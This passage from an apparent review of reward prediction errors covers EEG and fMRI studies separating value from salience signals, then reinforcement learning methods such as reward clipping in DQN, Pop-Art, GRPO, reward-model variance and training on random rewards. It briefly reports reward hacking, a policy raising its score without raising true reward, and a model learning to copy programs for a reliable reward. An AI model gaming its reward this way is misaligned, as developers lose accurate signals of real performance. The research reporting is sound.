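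In 2002 Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed that this voltage reflects dopamine's signed prediction error arriving at the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain's midline. In their theory, a burst of dopamine reduces activity there and a dip increases it.

The theory predicts a wider gap between the signals for good and bad news when the news is unexpected. Suppose a win is worth 1 unit and a miss is worth nothing. A win and a miss that each had a 25% chance of happening produce errors of +0.75 and −0.75, which are 1.5 apart. If each had a 75% chance, the errors would be +0.25 and −0.25, which are 0.5 apart. A signal that carried only the sign of the error would have the same gap in both cases, and an unsigned error would have no gap in either.

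An influential 2005 experiment by Greg Hajcak and colleagues found the sign-only pattern, in which bad news had the same effect whether or not people expected it. Paul, Angus and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the electrophysiological correlates of valence and expectancy in reward processing*, repeated the experiment in thirteen laboratories. This time the gap between responses to good and bad news was largest for unexpected outcomes, as Holroyd and Coles's theory predicts. Several methods of analysis gave consistent results, which makes this much stronger evidence than a single laboratory's failure to find an effect of expectation.

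Stewardson and Sambrook, in *Reward, salience and agency in event related potentials*, cite Thomas Sambrook and Jeremy Goslin's 2015 meta-analysis of 55 studies. It found that the reward positivity occurred between 240 and 340 milliseconds after feedback and was larger when prediction errors were larger.

In *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues*, Gao, Wilson and colleagues (2026) recorded 73 adults early and late in training and concluded that the reward positivity moves from the outcome to the cue during learning, like the TD error. Surprise also has its own effect on the voltage. In *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback*, unexpected feedback made the voltage more negative, but only when the feedback came immediately.

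### Omitted money and omitted pain

Experiments that use only money confound value with salience, because getting money is both good and salient, whereas getting nothing is both disappointing and uneventful. Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy (2013), in *The Feedback-Related Negativity Signals Salience Prediction Errors, Not Reward Prediction Errors*, separated the two by also using painful electric shocks to a finger. When an expected shock doesn't come, the outcome is good but uneventful.

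The "salience prediction error" in their title is the importance of what happens minus the importance of what the person expected, so it can be positive or negative, like the event error in the discussion of omitted shocks in mice. The table gives the values when money (worth +1) and a shock (worth −1) each have a 50% chance.

| What the person learns | Signed value error | Salience prediction error | Unsigned error |
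|---|---|---|---|
| Money is coming | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| No money is coming | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A shock is coming | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| No shock is coming | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If the voltage follows value, it should be more positive after news of money than after news of no money, and more negative after news of a shock than after news of no shock. If it follows salience, it should be more positive after news of either event. Talmi and colleagues found the salience pattern, with similar timing and shape for money and shocks. *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error* (Huang and Yu, 2014) also found that the voltage was more negative when an outcome was missing, whether the missing outcome was a win or a loss.

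*Reward positivity* (Heydari and Holroyd, 2016) challenged this conclusion. Heydari's 2015 master's thesis on the same question, *Feedback Related Negativity*, sets out the objections. Talmi and colleagues' participants only watched the outcomes, without doing anything to obtain or avoid them. The task was also complicated, with 16 combinations of outcome type, size, probability and delivery.

Heydari had 30 people choose the left or right arm of a virtual maze. In one condition they looked for 10 pence, and in the other they tried to avoid a shock. A picture of a fruit then indicated what they would get. The outcomes were random, but participants didn't know this.

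In the usual window of 240 to 340 milliseconds, the reward positivity for money was about 6.3 microvolts, but the voltage did not differ significantly between news of a shock and news of no shock. Between 400 and 500 milliseconds, the voltage was about 3.6 microvolts more positive after news of no shock, the direction expected of a value signal. Heydari interpreted this as a delayed reward positivity.

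This is better evidence against the salience account than for the value account. The salience account predicts a clear response to coming shocks in the usual window, and there wasn't one. But Heydari chose the later window after seeing that the difference was largest there, and another large brain response to feedback occurs at about the same time.

### Whether people act or only watch

Stewardson and Sambrook noticed that people passively received outcomes in the four studies that supported salience, but made choices in the two that supported value. They suggested that the scalp voltage contains both signals, with a salience response occurring early in both kinds of task and a value response occurring slightly later, mainly when people can learn which action works.

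The table uses invented numbers to show how the value and salience responses would add up. Each number is the voltage after good news minus the voltage after bad news. The value response is 4 units in active tasks and absent in passive ones. The salience response is always 2 units in size, but it is negative for noise because the good news there is that nothing will happen.

| Task | Money, early | Money, later | Unpleasant noise, early | Unpleasant noise, later |
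|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 |
| Passive | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |

In active tasks, the response to noise should therefore have the same sign as the response to money but appear later. In passive tasks it should have the opposite sign.

To test this, Stewardson and Sambrook gave 45 students four versions of one task. The students could win 2 pence or avoid a burst of loud noise, and they either chose between two keys or just watched. One key gave the better outcome 60% of the time and the other 40%. In the active versions, good outcomes made the voltage more positive for both money and noise. The effect appeared at 210 to 270 milliseconds for money and 270 to 320 milliseconds for noise, as predicted.

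In the passive versions, the response to money remained, but the response to noise was close to zero instead of reversed. Stewardson and Sambrook suggest that even watching produces a weak value response. In the table's units, a passive value response of 2 would cancel the early salience response to noise. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and it doesn't explain why the four earlier passive studies found a reversal. They also measured most of the effects at the times when those effects were significant, which tends to exaggerate their size.

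Instructions can have a similar effect. In a 2020 experiment that Stewardson and Sambrook describe, people told to focus on the accuracy of their predictions showed a reversed response to monetary losses. The response returned to its usual direction when they were told to focus on reward. The same outcomes can therefore produce a value-like or a salience-like voltage, depending on what the person is trying to do.

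Matching gains with losses also matters when a signal mixes value and salience. Suppose the voltage is the value error plus half the salience error. If money is as good as a shock is bad and both attract equal attention, the difference between getting the outcome and not getting it is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for money and −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 for the shock. If the shock is no worse but attracts three times as much attention, its difference becomes −1 + 1.5 = +0.5. Both differences are then positive, so the same mixture looks like a pure salience signal. *Temporal dissociation of salience and prediction error responses* used pleasant and unpleasant tastes matched for how much people liked or disliked them. This is a better comparison than money and shocks, but the matched tastes may still attract different amounts of attention.

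### Is the voltage graded?

The reward positivity might distinguish good outcomes from bad ones without encoding how good or bad they are. Stewardson and Sambrook estimated the size of each student's prediction errors from the student's choices. The size of positive errors was related to the voltage between 370 and 570 milliseconds, after the reward positivity, for both money and avoided noise. They found no comparable signal for negative errors. In their experiment, the brain seemed to register whether an outcome was good before it registered how much better than expected it was.

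Other experiments suggest an earlier graded response. *Mediofrontal event-related potentials in response to positive, negative and unsigned prediction errors* found a response to the size of positive prediction errors at 275 to 310 milliseconds, in a design that could separate value from salience. But Stewardson and Sambrook (2023) note that some studies found only a two-level response, even when the amount of reward varied continuously. Differences in the tasks may partly explain this disagreement, since people who only need to know whether they succeeded have little reason to process the exact amount.

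In an analysis by Hoy and colleagues (2021), losses produced a negative voltage towards the front of the head, and wins produced a positive voltage further back. Both responses grew with the size of the prediction error. For example, errors of −0.8, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.8 would produce frontal responses of −0.8, −0.2, 0 and 0, and responses further back of 0, 0, +0.2 and +0.8. An electrode that picked up both equally would record a signal identical to a signed prediction error, even though neither response encodes one on its own.

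Hoy and colleagues therefore call the signed signal an artefact of two overlapping responses, which is a good reason not to treat the scalp voltage as the output of a single calculation. But the two responses together still contain the sign and size of the error, because one occurs after losses and the other after wins. A brain area that received both could learn as well as one that received a single signed signal.

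### Scans of the striatum and insula

In a 2004 fMRI study, Caroline Zink and colleagues compared money that people received for a correct response with money that they received regardless of what they did. The nucleus accumbens and the caudate, another part of the striatum, responded more to earned money. This difference disappeared when the researchers replaced the money with something worthless, so button presses alone could not explain it. Skin responses and ratings confirmed that earned money was more salient, so the researchers concluded that the striatum's response depends on salience rather than value.

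The experiment shows that the striatum tracks more than the amount of money. But people also learn from earned money that their action worked, which they can't learn from unearned money. A learner that uses prediction errors to choose actions should therefore treat the two differently. Zink and colleagues also used no punishments, so they could not test whether the striatum would respond the same way to something equally salient but bad.

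Rutledge and colleagues (2010) scanned people's brains as they won or lost money in lotteries with known odds, then tested whether the activity satisfied the Caplin–Dean axioms for signed reward prediction errors. Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the axioms, but activity in the anterior insula did not and seemed closer to a salience signal. This is the clearest human evidence that different regions carry different signals after the same outcome. However, satisfying the axioms doesn't prove that a signal's strength is proportional to the error.

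*Omissions of threat trigger subjective relief and prediction error-like signaling* applied the same axioms to shocks that didn't come. Before each trial, 31 people read how likely a shock was and how strong it would be. Activity in the midbrain clusters that contain dopamine neurons was higher when the omitted shock would have been stronger. It also tended to be higher when the shock had been more likely, but this effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). A positive prediction error would produce both trends, since avoiding a worse or more likely shock is a bigger relief.

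Midbrain responses violated the remaining axiom, no-surprise equivalence, because they were larger for a fully expected shock than for fully expected safety. This difference could arise if the responses reflected both prediction error and physical impact, a combination that also explained dopamine release after air puffs in mice.

The experiment also misled people about the chance of a shock. They were told it was 25%, 50% or 75%, but they received one on a quarter of the trials at each stated probability. Anyone who noticed would have stopped relying on the stated odds, which could have weakened the effect of probability. The nucleus accumbens showed no response to omitted shocks, in contrast to several earlier studies.

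Brain scans can also separate value from salience before the outcome arrives. If an experiment uses only rewards, the two rise together. With two rewards worth +1 and +2 and two punishments worth −1 and −2, salience is 1, 2, 1 and 2, which is uncorrelated with value. In 2014 Thorsten Kahnt and colleagues used this logic with cues for pleasant and unpleasant outcomes. They looked at fine patterns of activity within a region instead of its average level. Patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, followed value on a single scale across rewards and punishments. In the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, an upper part followed value and a lower part followed salience.

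These results concern what people expected, so they don't identify regions that carry prediction errors. For errors about money, the evidence for a signed signal is strongest in the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, and the anterior insula is the best candidate for a signal that doesn't depend on valence. However, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, point to evidence that unexpected outcomes can activate the striatum whether they are good or bad.

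### Early signals and the accuracy of decisions

*Early Salience Signals Predict Interindividual Asymmetry in Decision Accuracy* reports simultaneous EEG and fMRI recordings, which combine the timing of EEG with the location of fMRI. The recordings showed an early response to feedback that involved the anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex, and a later one that involved the ventral striatum and part of the medial prefrontal cortex. A stronger early response was associated with a weaker later one. The order resembles the early and late parts of the dopamine response in monkeys, but the early human response comes at about 220 milliseconds, when the monkeys' neurons have usually begun to distinguish values, so it can't be a direct measure of the early dopamine burst.

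The 2024 study tested whether the early response affects how well people choose. In each trial, 33 volunteers chose between two symbols. In some blocks they could win 25 pence or nothing, and in others they could lose 25 pence or nothing. One symbol gave the better outcome 70% of the time, and the better symbol changed about every 20 trials. On average, people chose equally well in both kinds of block, but individuals differed.

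The researchers trained a program to tell from the EEG whether feedback came from a winning or a losing block. They compared wins with avoided losses, and missed wins with losses, so that the program could not rely on whether the outcome was good or bad. For each person, they calculated how much more distinctive the response was in one kind of block than in the other. In 26 people with usable data, this measure accounted for 56% of the variation in the difference in choice accuracy between the two kinds of block when calculated from good outcomes, and 50% when calculated from bad ones. People whose brains responded more distinctively to wins than to avoided losses tended to choose better in the winning blocks.

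The strength of the early response was not related to the unsigned prediction error, so the response did not simply reflect surprise. The researchers interpret it as motivational salience, mainly because of its timing and position on the scalp. But wins, losses and neutral outcomes appeared as different arrows, and the program may have used any difference between them, even though the researchers matched the arrows for brightness and complexity. Correlations this strong in 26 people often shrink in larger samples. To show that salience changes decisions, researchers would have to vary the feedback's salience while keeping the symbols and the money the same.

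## Training experiments that change or remove the size of the reward

Researchers can multiply all of an artificial learner's rewards by 1,000, cap the large ones or replace a score with a pass or fail, and then see what the learner does differently. Although these experiments can't show what dopamine encodes, they show what a learner loses when its signal no longer includes the size of the reward. They also show that a training method can discard size even when the reward contains it.

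### Clipping game scores

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network called DQN to play a wide range of Atari games. DQN estimates the value of each available action and learns from TD errors. Its reward was the increase in the game's score, but games award very different numbers of points. Winning a rally in Pong earns 1 point, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. To use the same settings for every game, the researchers clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, so that any reward above 1 became 1. They clipped the TD errors to the same range.

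When a game awards only whole numbers of points, clipping keeps just the sign of each reward. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that DQN therefore maximises how often it scores instead of how much. By their figures, a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 25 points. Five pellets score far less than a 1,600-point ghost, but after clipping they count as 5 and the ghost as 1. The learned values are still graded, because the learner adds up clipped rewards over time.

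A smaller learning rate can compensate for larger rewards, but no single rate suits 57 games with rewards of different sizes. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that doubling the values a network has to learn quadruples the updates to its lower layers, and large updates can damage what the network has already learned. With full-sized rewards, the typical size of an update varied between games by a factor of more than a million. Clipping the rewards reduced that factor to almost ten thousand.

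### Pop-Art and the return of full-sized rewards

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a method called Pop-Art that keeps the full rewards but lets the network work on a standard scale. The program tracks the mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, of the values the network is supposed to learn. It subtracts μ from each target and divides by σ before training on it. To recover a value from the network's output, g, it reverses the calculation:

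V = σg + μ

An unusually large reward changes μ and σ, which would change every value the network has learned if nothing else were adjusted. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 5 and the network's output for some situation is 2, so the value is 5 × 2 + 10 = 20. If μ rises to 50 and σ to 100, the same output would give a value of 250. Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer at the same time, so that the output becomes −0.3 and the value stays at 20.

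The researchers trained a later version of DQN on 57 games, once with clipping and once with Pop-Art and full-sized rewards. The average scores of some of the trained agents were:

| Game | Random play | Clipped rewards | Full rewards with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 60,142 | 589 |

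In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent had no preference for ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved and scored more over the whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor, which made both agents neglect rewards more than about a dozen seconds away. Accurate reward sizes can therefore lead to a lower total score if the agent neglects later rewards.

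Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was close to zero. However, Pop-Art both restores the size of rewards and rescales the updates. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) helps to separate these effects in a single agent that learned all 57 games. With Pop-Art, the agent's median score, where 100% is human performance, was 110% with clipped rewards and 101% with full-sized ones. Without Pop-Art, it was about 60% with clipped rewards and close to zero with full-sized ones. Once rescaling had made learning stable, restoring the size of rewards did not raise the median score.

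This result depends on the games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that counting rewards regardless of size happens to suit the design of many Atari games. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), several later Atari agents kept some information about size by compressing the values that the network learns. Compression shrinks large values much more than small ones but keeps them in order, so a ghost still counts for more than a pellet, but less than 64 times as much.

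*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tests the effect of reward scale alone. A standard learner played Catch, a simple game, in 12 runs for each setting. It scored 0.99 with ordinary rewards but only 0.002 when the researchers multiplied every reward by 1,000, although this did not change the best policy. Pop-Art brought the score back to 0.996. With rewards 1,000 times smaller, the learner stayed near the level of random play with or without Pop-Art. One possible reason is that programmers often set a minimum for σ to avoid numerical errors, which would leave very small rewards small.

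### Group-normalised training of language models

A language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece. After it has learned from a large body of existing text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The policy is then the model itself, and the action is a whole response. Many of the methods in use learn no values. They compare each response with other responses to the same task. One of the most popular, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), dates from 2024 and works as follows:

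1. The model writes several responses to the same task, often 16.
2. A program gives each response a reward, r. For a maths problem, this may be a verifiable reward, such as 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation. A tiny constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero.
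4. The program applies the policy gradient, making responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The table shows some groups of four responses.

| Rewards | Reward minus the mean | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | −25, −25, −25, 75 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.9, 1 | −0.525, −0.325, 0.375, 0.475 | −1.21, −0.75, 0.87, 1.10 |
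| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | −0.0025, −0.0025, −0.0025, 0.0075 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

A success worth 100 has the same effect as a success worth 1, so the absolute scale is lost, but the relative spacing within a group is preserved. In the third group, the gap between rewards of 0.9 and 1 is half the gap between 0 and 0.2, and the gaps between the corresponding advantages have the same ratio. When all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from them, whether they are all good or all bad. In the last group, a difference of 0.01 has as much effect as a difference of 1. This is useful if the difference is real, but if it is noise, the model learns from it as strongly as it would from a difference of 1.

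The advantage of a response also depends on the best and worst rewards in its group. With rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 1, each response that earns 1 has an advantage of +0.58. If one of them earns 100 instead, the advantages of the other two fall to −0.57, almost as low as that of the response that earned 0. The response that earned 100 has an advantage of +1.73, the highest possible in a group of four.

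GRPO uses the same rescaling that Schultz proposed for dopamine neurons. In the monkeys, these neurons' response to the pictures still reflected the absolute amount of juice, but GRPO stores no values, so it has no equivalent signal. This hardly matters for a single task, since the model doesn't choose its tasks. But one network usually has to learn thousands of tasks, and if a designer makes the rewards for some of them ten times as large, GRPO gives those tasks no extra weight.

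Some related methods don't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO does. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the group's mean, and RLOO subtracts the mean of the other responses in the group. With either method, multiplying all the rewards by ten makes the update ten times larger.

### How the success rate sets the weight of a task

With binary rewards, GRPO's advantages depend only on p, the fraction of responses that are correct. The mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). If 1 response in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and each of the others has −0.26. If 15 are correct, each has +0.26 and the incorrect one has −3.87. The mean reward rises as the model improves, but it stays between the two reward values, so training keeps favouring correct responses. GRPO therefore avoids the problem of the sign-only value learner, whose reference point moved until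 it reached the median.

The success rate p, the fraction of responses in a group that are correct, affects how much each task counts. If advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, each correct response has an advantage of 1 − p. Together, the correct responses push the model towards correct responses with a weight of p(1 − p), and the incorrect ones push it away from mistakes with the same weight. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the weight to √(p(1 − p)).

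Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compare these weights with several others. One of them, Linear-R, has a weight of 1 − p, which comes from dividing by p instead of the standard deviation.

| Correct responses out of 16 | Weight without division | Weight in GRPO | Weight in Linear-R |
|---|---|---|---|
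| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both standard methods give the most weight to tasks that the model solves about half the time, and this effect is stronger without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. A task with one correct response in 16 gets 48% of the weight of a task solved half the time in GRPO, but only 23% without the division.

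The two methods therefore maximise different quantities. Without the division, training maximises the average success rate, so an improvement from 5% to 15% on one task counts as much as an improvement from 45% to 55% on another. Heckel and colleagues explain that GRPO with binary rewards maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p), where p is the success rate on a task. On that scale, the first improvement is 0.34 and the second is 0.20.

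If a model solves a task 1% of the time, all 16 responses in a group will fail about 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups under either standard method. Linear-R gives every wrong response an advantage of −1, even when all 16 are wrong. This makes the model less likely to repeat those responses, but it doesn't indicate which responses would be correct.

Heckel and colleagues tested the weights on a small language model that had to combine given numbers into a target number. The model solved about 2.5% of the problems at first, and about 74% after 150 to 200 training steps with every method. GRPO and RLOO then stopped improving, while Linear-R and two similar weightings continued to about 80%. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore made little difference here, but favouring hard problems helped. They attribute the gain to the hard problems that GRPO and RLOO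 give little weight. However, a method that weighted all problems equally also stopped at about 74%, although it gives hard problems much more weight than GRPO does. The gain may come from giving hard problems more weight than easy ones. The methods performed about equally well on models that already solved 30% or 40% of their problems when reinforcement learning began.

### Turning graded rewards into binary ones

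A binary reward gives the same score to a nearly right response and a hopeless one. To measure how much this harms training, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw a box around the main object in a photograph in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. The graded reward was the overlap between the network's box and the correct one (the area they share divided by the total area they cover), which ranges from 0 to 1. Two other versions used a binary reward, which was 1 if the overlap exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold was 0.5 in one version and 0.75 in the other.

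For the graded reward, the researchers used their own method, TailRL, which treats a score as a series of pass marks. At each level of reward, the responses that exceed that level share the credit equally. With rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, three responses share the credit up to 0.2, two share it from 0.2 to 0.9, and the best response gets all of it from 0.9 to 1. The four credits are 0, 0.07, 0.42 and 0.52. The step from 0.9 to 1 adds more credit than the step from 0 to 0.2 because fewer responses reach it. A binary reward has only one pass mark, so TailRL becomes identical to an existing method, MaxRL, which the researchers used for the two binary versions.

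The table gives the approximate fraction of photographs on which the trained network's box exceeded each level of overlap.

| Reward during training | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, threshold 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Binary, threshold 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Graded | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Each binary reward worked as well as the graded one up to its own threshold and worse above it. With a threshold of 0.5, overlaps of 0.55 and 0.95 get the same reward, so the network is not trained to produce the better box. Sampling more boxes per photograph did not fix this, because the rewards still did not distinguish between boxes above the threshold. But if a designer only needs boxes that meet a known standard, a binary reward set at that standard seems to work as well as a graded one in this task.

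The choice of update rule can matter more than whether the reward is graded. GRPO and RLOO were trained on the graded overlap and used 1,024 boxes per photograph, yet they passed the 0.5 mark less often than TailRL did with 16. Since the binary versions matched TailRL at that mark, MaxRL with a binary reward appears to have done better there than GRPO with a graded one.

In another experiment by Ramasubramanian and colleagues, a language model had to rewrite slow programs to run faster. Its reward was the speed-up, or 0 if the new program gave wrong results. Before training, 74.4% of its programs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO taught the model to copy the original program, which reliably gives a reward of 1. With TailRL, the model made more mistakes, but its average reward reached 2.92. So copying did not maximize average reward,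 which is what GRPO and RLOO are meant to increase. Copies were already common and received a higher reward than a typical attempt, so those methods probably reinforced copying before the model had produced many fast programs.

In a maze task, GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably when the starting model almost never found a shortest path, even though the reward gave more partial credit to paths that ended closer to the goal.

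### When small differences reverse an update

Graded rewards can also make training more fragile. Reinforcement learning often makes a language model's responses longer, so designers add a preference for short ones. One rule, GR³, rescales each response's quality reward according to its length before the program computes advantages. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this reverses an update, so that the model learns to avoid a response that quality alone would have reinforced, or to favor one that quality alone would have discouraged.

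One experiment used stored responses to open-ended tasks such as creative writing. It applied GR³ first to the original graded rewards and then to binary versions of the same rewards. It made the binary versions in four ways, for example by giving a reward of 1 to the best quarter of responses in each group.

| Source of the quality reward | Updates reversed with graded rewards | Updates reversed with binary rewards |
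|---|---|---|
| A network trained to score responses | 5.08% | 0.10% |
| A language model checking a list of criteria | 18.56% | 0.15% |
| A language model giving an overall score | 11.54% | 0.66% |
| Average | 11.73% | 0.30% |

A simplified example, in which a short response gets a bonus of 0.08, shows why.

| Quality reward | Advantage from quality alone | Length bonus | Advantage after the bonus |
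|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.03 | 0.08 | +0.03 |
| 0.72 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 0.74 | +0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.76 | +0.03 | 0 | +0.01 |

The worst response now has the highest advantage. The bonus also raises the group's average, so the third response's advantage changes from slightly positive to slightly negative even though its own reward is the same. If the quality rewards were 0, 0, 1 and 1, the advantages would start at −0.5 and +0.5, and a bonus of 0.08 could not reverse any of them. Dividing by the standard deviation would not help with the graded rewards, because it never changes an advantage's sign.

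The comparison reuses fixed responses, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained on binary rewards from the start. Weng and colleagues did test whether the reversals matter in training with graded rewards. They measured how much of the quality gain from ordinary reinforcement learning a model kept when it also learned to write responses about 30% shorter. With GR³, the model kept 75.5% of the gain. When they set every reversed advantage to zero, it kept 86.8%.

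Their own method computes advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus only to shorter responses that already have a positive advantage. The bonus is larger when the good responses in a group are similar in quality. This method preserved 102.0% of the gain, so the shorter responses were on average slightly better than the longer ones. When they fixed the bonus at one strength for all groups, the figure fell to 82.0%, even though no update changed direction. Both the sign and the size of the advantages therefore affected what the model learned.

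### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

When responses can't be checked automatically, developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to score them in line with human preferences. They usually judge it by its accuracy, the fraction of pairs of responses that it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the distance between scores affects the speed of learning.

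Suppose a policy chooses between four responses with equal probability.

| Response | True reward | Score from model X | Score from model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.8 |

Model X ranks all six pairs correctly, and model Y ranks four. But the policy gradient depends on how far each score is from the average, and X's scores are almost equal to each other. With an ordinary policy gradient and no rescaling, the first update raises the average true reward about 29 times as much under Y as under X. In the long run X gives the better result, because it leads to response 4, while Y leads to response 3. Razin and colleagues connect low accuracy with reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without raising its true reward.

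They measure the spread of scores by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, over the responses that the policy is likely to give. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

variance^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that is almost completely inaccurate. This can happen because their measure of accuracy counts all pairs of possible responses equally, including many that the policy would almost never write. Both proofs assume exact calculations and very small steps, and the second also assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response. They report that experiments on language models with up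 to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some of these experiments, training worked better with a reward model whose scores were more spread out than with the true reward.

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of a binary reward is p(1 − p). This is also the task's weight in training when the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A model that almost always fails therefore learns slowly, even if the automatic check is perfect.

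GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would remove model X's disadvantage in the example by spreading the four scores further apart. Yet Razin and colleagues write that their conclusions hold for GRPO in practice. One possible reason is that scores can have a low variance because nearly all responses receive the same score, in which case most groups contain no differences to enlarge. Where the differences are tiny, the division also magnifies any errors in the scores.

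A reward model can also give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly identical scores to another's, just as a marking scheme might give a beginner's essays between 2 and 8 out of 10 and every expert's essay a 10. To predict how well a reward model will train a policy, developers therefore need to know more than its accuracy, including which policy it will train.

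## Training on random rewards and on rewards for surprise

The training rewards described so far all carried some information about quality, even when they were coarse or inaccurate. Rewards assigned at random carry none, yet in 2025 researchers reported that some language models became much better at mathematics when trained on them.

### Better at maths after coin tosses

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba. Before this training, the model solved about half of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Rewarding any response in the required format raised it by 13.8 points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

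The effect depended on the model family. Random rewards had little effect on Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models, or made them worse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and again found a large gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but none for a Llama model of similar size.

### How a reward with no information can change a policy

Suppose a model writes four responses to a problem, two right and two wrong, and a coin toss decides whether each is rewarded. If the tosses reward only the two right ones, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as a perfect checker would give. The opposite result is equally likely and produces the opposite update, so the average update over all possible tosses is zero.

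However, a training run doesn't average over all possible tosses. It makes one update, samples new responses from the changed policy, and tosses again. These updates are not small. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the average size of an advantage is 0.97 with coin-toss rewards and groups of 16. It would be about 1 with a perfect checker and a problem that the model solves half the time.

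In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) compare the resulting random changes in the policy to genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads through a small population by chance. In their model, the changes shrink with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group size halves them. They also shrink as one kind of response takes over. In the standard model of genetic drift, a variant that starts with a 70% share eventually takes over the whole population 70% of the time and dies out otherwise. A policy that drifted this way from 70% correct would end up always right in 70% of runs and always wrong in the rest. Average accuracy across runs would stay at 70%, even though every run would have changed substantially.

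Drift can therefore explain why a run changes, but not why Qwen's accuracy rose on average. For the average to rise, something must make helpful changes more likely or larger than harmful ones. The rival explanations differ on what that is.

### Memorised answers and low starting scores

Wu and colleagues suspected data contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems and their answers during its original training on text from the internet. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

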